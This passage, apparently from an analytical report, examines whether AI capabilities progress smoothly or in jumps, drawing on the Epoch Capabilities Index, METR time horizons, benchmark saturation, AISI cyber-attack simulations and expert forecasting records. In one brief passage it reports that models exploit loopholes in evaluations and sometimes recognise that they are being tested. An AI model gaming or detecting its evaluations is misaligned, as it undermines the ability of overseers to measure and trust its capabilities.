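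A narrow jump may also do limited damage, because the model's other skills would still limit what it can do. Shah and colleagues conclude that the evidence for approximate continuity is "relatively robust", though they accept that no theory rules out a large jump. Their evidence supports this conclusion for general ability, but much less for any single dangerous task, because predictions for individual tasks have larger errors and the experiments cover only tasks that researchers chose to test.

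### Getting more out of the same model

The experiments so far mostly change the model and keep the method of using it fixed. Wei and colleagues looked at elicitation, which changes the method, and found that some techniques help only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only at about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped at about 10²³ FLOP.

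Another team soon obtained the same instruction-following behaviour from models of a different design that were smaller than the second threshold. The scale at which a technique starts to work therefore depends on details such as model design, and an early failure in small models doesn't prove that small models lack the ability.

A threshold of this kind is the point at which step-by-step prompting overtakes ordinary prompting, and it can occur without a jump in either method's results. Suppose ordinary prompting gives scores of 20%, 25% and 30% at three model sizes, and step-by-step prompting gives 10%, 25% and 45%. Step-by-step prompting then halves the smallest model's score, makes no difference to the middle one's, and raises the largest one's by half. Shah and colleagues note that average performance with step-by-step prompting rises smoothly with scale.

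Elicitation may also explain part of the original dispute. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the view that emergent abilities arise because larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and later training makes them better at following instructions. If so, some of the smaller models may have failed because they couldn't use the test's examples or instructions. The Qwen models that failed to answer in the multiple-choice format illustrate how a low score can come from either a lack of knowledge or an inability to show it. These two causes have very different implications for how soon a dangerous ability might appear.

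Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and others for the finding that many techniques applied after initial training improve a model's abilities using little computation compared with training a new model. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes such techniques as an increasingly important source of progress. One is to let a model use more computation to produce intermediate steps before its answer, which has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

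This limits what we can conclude from the scaling experiments. Many of them keep the prompts and surrounding software fixed to isolate the effect of scale. Real systems gain scale and better prompts and software at the same time, so their abilities may jump by more than these experiments suggest. A technique that needs few resources but brings a large gain would also break continuity in inputs, unless discovering it took a correspondingly large effort.

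A safety test of a released model can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because the test measures the model together with a particular way of using it. If someone later finds a better prompt, tool or piece of surrounding software, the test no longer shows what people can do with the model. Everyone with access can adopt the new technique as soon as they hear of it, without training a new model or buying more chips, which removes much of the usual delay before new abilities spread.

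Shah and colleagues say this could be destabilising when outsiders discover a technique that works through ordinary access to a model. The developer can still add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model if it runs on the developer's own servers, but can't take back parameters that people have already downloaded.

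## What capability measurements from 2023 to 2026 show

The scores of released models over time capture improvements that controlled experiments leave out, but the tests also change. A change in the trend may reflect faster AI progress or different test questions.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because at first nearly every model fails it and later nearly every model passes. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (41 in the version Epoch AI describes) into one scale. It uses item response theory, which Epoch AI says examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

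Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope α for each benchmark. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so the index can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026 even if no single benchmark is informative about both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

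### A small jump and a steeper slope

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports this as a 90% acceleration. A later Epoch AI analysis dates the faster trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

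| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The biggest single step in this data is the 6.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. At the old trend of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken ten months. It took three, so o1-mini arrived about seven months early. The step to o1 was almost as large. The two steps together put the record about 13 months ahead of the old trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required to count a jump.

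The old rate is uncertain, though. Epoch AI advises caution about its estimates from before 2023, and between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record rose by only 3 points a year. At that slower rate, the record would have reached o1's score nearly four years later than it did.

From o1 to Claude Fable 5, the record rose by 13.4 points a year, faster than before o1. If o1 had brought only a jump, the record would then have returned to its earlier rate of growth. Most of the change since 2024 is therefore an acceleration, which began with a modest jump.

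Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested this more formally by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four measures had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards, and a pair of separate straight lines fit those three best. A hyperbolic curve, the shape that a self-reinforcing loop would eventually produce, predicted less well. This is evidence against a runaway loop over the period tested, but a loop that had only just started would be hard to detect.

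### The record of November 2026

For nearly two years the index stayed close to the new line. Extended from GPT-5 at 14 points a year, that line reaches about 165 in early September 2026, and Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167. The line reaches about 168 in mid-November. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, shows Claude Fable 5.2 holding the record that month at 174, six points above the line and about five months ahead of it.

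Epoch AI's 90% range for a top model extends about three points either way, so a six-point difference is probably more than noise. But the scale may have shifted, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, scores 126 in the table above but 122 on Globaia's chart. Even if the scale hasn't shifted, one high score isn't enough to tell a one-time jump from a new acceleration. If the next few records rise at 14 points a year from 174, the high score was a one-time jump.

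A deeper objection is that any such index may be unable to measure the speed of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that benchmarks may only rank models, without showing how far apart they are. Suppose three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 30. Another scale could rank them in the same order but score them 10, 20 and 40, and progress would seem to accelerate. The spacing on Epoch AI's scale comes from the assumed formula. The same is true of IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both.

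A scale like this can't settle I. J. Good's question about an intelligence explosion, but the acceleration it shows in 2024 is probably not just a product of the scale. METR's time horizons use a different unit, hours of human work, and Epoch AI estimates that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so they are better evidence of acceleration on those tasks than of acceleration in everything.

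### A steeper slope at one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest published evidence for a second acceleration. It draws on Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined from August to October 2026 and which included scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

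As hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its points aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. But the public index gives a rough check. Anthropic's best score there rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5. This calculation uses only three models, but anyone can repeat it.

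Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the record when it came out, and Claude Fable 5 set a new one. Anthropic gained 15.6 points in between while the record rose by 12.5, so about a fifth of the gain came from closing the gap. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also noted that 1.4 might be too low, because other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

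Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further worries from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is.

Observers still disagree about whether this is a lasting acceleration or another one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Globaia cites writers at the newsletter Scheme who think a one-time jump still fits the evidence as well as a self-reinforcing loop does. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found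 most informative.

Progress at Anthropic probably accelerated, by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research. If that is right, the loop described earlier is already noticeable, but one year of faster progress doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

### How METR's time horizons have grown

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then running the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve crosses those success rates. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time an expert needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

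If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as was nearly the case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve gives a probability of *h*/(*h* + *t*) that the model completes a task of length *t*, where *h* is its 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of one hour, it succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, was "at least 16 hours". The horizon therefore doubled at least four times in about 13 months. No release was more than a few months ahead of that pace, so the horizon rose rapidly but did not jump.

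The estimated pace of progress depends on the start date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its own estimate of that pace from METR's 80% time horizons.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| AISI, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

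All three of METR's figures come from the same January 2026 release. The 89-day figure uses the fewest models, so a few strong ones could distort it most easily. A doubling time of about four months is a safer estimate. Globaia gives METR's later figure as 129 days, and Epoch AI's 40% acceleration would also shorten a doubling time of 196 days to 140.

That is still a real acceleration compared with the years before, although changes to the test contributed to it. METR had just added longer tasks to its suite and removed flawed ones, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the estimated pace rose considerably with the new version. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been moving computation into reinforcement learning, which started from a tiny share of the total. Computation for reinforcement learning can grow much faster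 than the total for a few years, but only until it makes up a large share.

In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical model, which cut the values for recent AI models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress.

### When models outgrow the test

The uncertainty is much larger at the top of the scale. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. That is a range of 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

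The reason is a shortage of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January release raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If, for simplicity, all 31 took 12 hours and the simple formula above held, a model that completed 15 of them would have a horizon of 11 hours. Completing 27 would give a horizon of 81 hours, and completing 30 would give 360 hours, so three more successes at the top of the range would more than quadruple the result.

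In June 2026, METR published three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours) and warned that none was robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress. Two of the three are far beyond the 16 hours that METR's task suite can measure. The model scored 161.1 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Claude Fable 5, so there is no independent evidence of a jump to 270 hours.

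Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, and sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a tester discards a success because the model bypassed the task, the model's estimated time horizon can fall several-fold when it is near the top of the scale.

In November 2026 METR released a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which it describes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The difficulty of measuring capabilities is awkward for the tipping-point argument, because its proponents most need to detect an acceleration in 2026, and the best-known instrument for detecting one stopped giving clear readings that spring.

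### Work that is harder to score

Some of METR's new tasks also require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their judgement therefore lags behind their coding and mathematics, as Cunningham and colleagues expected.

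The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks this gap undermines the whole picture. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. In that work, models manage much shorter tasks than the chart suggests. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that models can complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Naam attributes the difference to benchmark designers, who need tasks that can be scored mechanically and so choose tidier ones than people meet in real jobs.

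The gap in level is convincing because it matches the results of the trial on Epoch AI's own work that Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The evidence for slower growth is weaker, because four months is about one doubling at METR's pace, and staff may give a better model harder jobs, which would hold down its success rate while its ability rises. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published comparable detail.

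It matters a great deal whether these risks involve work that can be scored automatically. Running a company or a government department takes plenty of judgement that nobody can score this way, while someone breaking into a computer soon knows whether the attempt worked.

### Why narrow tests look abrupt

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen far more suddenly than either broad measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

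Much of this follows from the formula behind Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark and notes that where the curve is steep, "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". The next table shows two invented benchmarks of equal difficulty. In both columns, the model's capability starts ten points below that difficulty and rises by a steady 14 points a year.

| Months | Steep benchmark (α = 0.5) | Shallow benchmark (α = 0.1) |
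|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 6 | 18% | 43% |
| 12 | 88% | 60% |
| 18 | 99.6% | 75% |

Someone who saw only the benchmark with the steep rise would report a breakthrough in the second half of the first year, though the same progress had been under way all along. Scores on a narrow test tend to rise steeply because its questions are alike, so a model that can answer one can soon answer most of them. A broad test mixes easy and hard questions, so its scores rise over a much longer period.

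ARC-AGI-3 fits the steep case well. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on the test, is at 155 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-6 Astra is at 167. With a slope of about 0.5, those 12 points are enough to raise a score from 0.5% to 63%. Claude Opus 5 scored an intermediate 30% in July, so even on this test, models did not go from failure to success in one step.

Scores on new benchmarks are also likely to start at the flat bottom of the curve, because designers choose questions that current models fail. Scores soon reach the steep part. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Steady progress would therefore produce a long list of tests on which scores rose from near zero to near 100%, so such a list is weak evidence of a break in the trend.

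GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day with two different harnesses. The harness that produced the higher score used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Because the model was the same, the extra 37 points came entirely from elicitation. A graph that joined the March score to the 99.9% would mix a change in models with a change in method.

Comparing scores over time can also mislead on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

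The correction can't explain much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answer keys and no model could get credit for them, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and a model that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the sound problems. A rise from 9% to 97.6% in 14 months is nearly as large as one from 5%. The record on the general index rose by about 20 points over the same period, which is enough to produce such a change on a benchmark where scores rise fairly steeply with capability.

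So neither test is good evidence that general ability jumped, but both support the threshold version of the argument, because a dangerous task may be as narrow as either test.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Of the abilities these measurements cover, carrying out cyberattacks comes closest to being dangerous. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 the newest models had exceeded that trend too. A sixteenfold increase would take about 19 months at the second rate, 13 months less than at the first.

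AISI may have revised its estimate because it had measured the old pace badly, rather than because progress accelerated. But results have also exceeded the revised trend, which makes an acceleration more likely.

AISI also built a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months later, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A test that counted only complete attacks would have missed the earlier model's partial progress and then shown a jump from zero to 30%.

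Ten attempts is a small sample, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Luck may also have made the gap in completed attacks larger than the underlying difference between the two models. If every step carried the same risk of ending the attack, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, but it would still fail all ten attempts about one time in eleven.

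This is the clearest case in the data of a threshold reached through gradual progress rather than a sudden jump. Partial progress can give warning, and AISI could see it because it had divided the attack into steps and scored each one. Testers can do the same for any dangerous task they know how to break down.

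## How forecasts of AI progress compared with events

A capability can improve quickly and still arrive later than people expected. A fair record of expectations also has to include the predictions that nobody now has a reason to repeat.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the surveys that Shah and colleagues cite on when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. It has run four so far, each time inviting researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) came from the 2016 survey, so the answers can be compared over time. The newest results came out in September 2026, but Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that AI Impacts collected them in December 2024.

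| Survey | Year of 50% chance | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

(Shah and colleagues give the 2022 date as 2060.)

The surveys' forecast date barely moved from 2016 to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Individual forecasters also changed their minds. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared the computation used to train AI with estimates of the computation done by the human brain, and put her median date for AI that transforms the world at 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040.

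If a group's forecasts already take account of all the available evidence, its next revision is as likely to move the date later as earlier. Large revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggest that the forecasters had underestimated AI progress. They don't prove it, because nobody can check a forecast of 2061 yet.

The trend also looks less one-sided over a longer period. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a repost of an older paper, describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by about 2040 to 2050. Expectations apparently moved later before they moved earlier, and 2042 is back within that range. But the comparison is loose, because the older survey used an easier standard and many of its respondents were attending conferences on human-level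 AI.

### What a survey can show

The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than any of these revisions. In the newest AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. Yet a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too, so both dates can't be right. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the question about jobs also requires economic deployment, but it asked when machines could take over occupations, not when employers would use them. AI Impacts considers the reason for the gap unclear.

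This makes "sooner than expected" ambiguous even for the same people. If such machines appeared in 2035, they would be seven years early by one answer and 63 by the other.

Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the forecast date by ten to fifteen years. This casts more doubt on the dates than on the trend. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researchers assign wordings to respondents at random and use nearly identical questions each time. Any bias from the wording should therefore be roughly the same each year.

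The survey's results also depend on who answers. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its addresses. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and they expected these machines earlier. Both gaps probably make the survey's date later than the field's average opinion. That opinion may still be wrong, since building AI systems gives people little practice at predicting when events decades away will happen. AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

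### Predictions that were too late

Forecasts with short deadlines are better evidence, because events can prove them wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants had given to four results in AI.

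| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four outcomes all depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Even so, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 on the experts'.

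The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean energy and carbon removal. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount. Both sets of errors came from the same forecasting method, but only the errors about AI support the tipping-point argument.

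Individual participants also did no better overall than a formula that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The formula's overall performance therefore doesn't mean that it would have predicted the Olympiad result.

A 2025 study of biological risk by the same institute comes closer to testing the claim, which is about risks rather than abilities. Most participants didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model appears to have done so by April 2025. The median expert had estimated that this ability would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Answering written questions is easier than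 working in a laboratory, though, so the risk may not have risen as much as the experts estimated.

Forecasters also underestimated progress in programming. They expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest programming, to be 14%, but it was 33%.

Some early results are consistent with the forecasts. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, so they can presumably do this already. Someone who gives even odds by 2028 should not be surprised if it happens in 2026.

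### Predictions that were too early

Herbert Simon predicted that machines would master all human work within twenty years, by 1980. If the researchers surveyed in 2024 are right that this will happen in 2042, he was 62 years too early. The historian Henry Adams had made a similar but more sweeping mistake. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how he took the rate at which coal output doubled, extended it to technology and then to thought, and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

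Self-driving cars, a more recent case, spread far more slowly than the industry had promised. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. The capability did exist by then, since Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix that year. Musk was also selling cars, so his date is poor evidence of what a disinterested expert would have predicted.

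*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is a better test because it made many measurable predictions. Its authors later found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later estimate was nearer 75%. At those rates, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take 32 to 37 months, which is about a year late. The authors graded their own work, but they had little reason to exaggerate how far progress had fallen behind their scenario.

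Within a year, forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their predicted date for "weakly general AI" 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. The question's criteria may explain part of the delay, because one system must pass several specific tests, including an old Atari game, and AI companies have little reason to run them all.

Several of the late forecasts were about test scores, while Simon and Musk made claims about all human work or a product in wide use. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscured this difference between a capability and its effects. The tournament drew on a broad group with no stake in fast progress, whereas the people who wrote the scenario were already convinced that AI would move very quickly. We can't use either group's record to judge how far to correct the other's.

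### What Rutherford's mistake proves

The best-known example of an expert getting a forecast wrong is Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was the leading nuclear physicist of his time, and people often cite his mistake as a reason to doubt AI researchers who think the danger is far off.

If experts dismissed 1,000 technologies as remote and ten of them appeared within a decade, the experts would have been right 99% of the time. Later generations would hear only about the ten, because correct dismissals leave nothing to write about. Simon's prediction is remembered for the same reason, although his mistake was to expect progress too early. To estimate how often experts are wrong, researchers have to choose the questions before they know the answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute did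 in 2022.

The details also make Rutherford look less foolish. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that they would never be a practical source of power. Szilard's idea relied on neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. Szilard had no suitable material until the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938, and the first bomb came more than six years after that. Someone following neutron physics would have had years of warning, much more than someone relying on Rutherford's reputation.

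The case shows that a great expert can confidently dismiss a technology that is only a few years away. That is enough to reject the argument that we can safely ignore a technology because experts say it is remote. But it gives no reason to think that any particular technology will arrive early.

### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a broader lesson from such cases in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In groups of three, somebody reported it 38% of the time, compared with the 98% expected if each had been as likely to act as a student alone. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the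 time.

According to Yudkowsky, people in the room already suspect a fire but are afraid of looking foolish. An alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so leaving becomes socially acceptable. He argued that there will be no such alarm for AGI. There will be signs, but people will always be able to dispute them, and experts may still think AGI is distant shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one.

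These examples have the same weakness as Rutherford's. Fermi's is even weaker, because someone who calls ten things 90% certain should expect to be wrong about one. The argument about social pressure doesn't depend on these examples, so it needs a separate answer.

Katja Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) is probably the best reply to the argument that AI will have no fire alarm. Grace accepts that there may be no single decisive signal but doubts that people need one. The students in the smoke experiment had a few minutes and mostly sat in silence, whereas people worried about AI have years to talk to each other, collect evidence and make it respectable to act on it.

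Some later events support her. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and many other AI researchers signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Fisher and Severini report that within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and said that the alarm bells were loudest from its developers. AI Impacts' surveys also serve partly as an alarm, because they show each researcher what the others privately believe. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

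Admitting to the worry is therefore no longer embarrassing. But the same respondents split almost evenly on what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether people would speak up, but his narrower point still holds, because many respondents see signs of danger and don't agree on when to act.

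### Why current forecasts differ by decades

Forecasts made since late 2024 range from the present to the end of the century. The most extreme early answer comes from an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes. The other new entries in the table come from Sarma and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

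| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 22% of those polled, October 2026 | AGI | Already here |
| Some leaders of AI companies, early 2026 | AGI | Within one to four years |
| Tentative extrapolations, September 2026 | AI does research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that can build its own successor | 60% chance by end of 2028 |
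| Prediction markets and computation-based models, early 2026 | AGI | 2030s |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |

Much of this spread comes from asking about different events. The Cybernews poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition excludes physical work and sets no limit on cost, so someone can believe that such a system exists today and still expect machines that do everything more cheaply than people to take until 2042. The dates of the forecasts also matter. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had seen almost none of the past two years' progress, and their answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

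But people also disagree about the same event. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI would gradually move from assisting with AI research towards doing it independently, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers can see unpublished results, which may make them better informed, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues report another forecast from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave only an 8 to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computation would triple by 2029. People who think that chance is too low will probably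 expect AGI sooner.

Researchers also disagree about whether present methods are enough to reach AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of respondents thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought that it already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore have held both views, though the poll was too small for the exact share to mean much. Andrew Ng had treated the need for new ideas as a reason to think human-level AI was remote, but some researchers evidently now expect those ideas soon.

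Fisher and Severini think people disagree most deeply over whether a machine can be intelligent in the relevant sense, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off, rather than over technical questions. This is plausible for the question they study, whether AGI will transform society, but it explains less about shorter forecasts, such as the one for the Mathematical Olympiad, which events settled within three years. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data, which is harder to explain away.

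Track records have so far not helped much in choosing between them. In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more accurate about the near future didn't hold consistently different views about long-term risk. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

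## Which predicted harms have arrived

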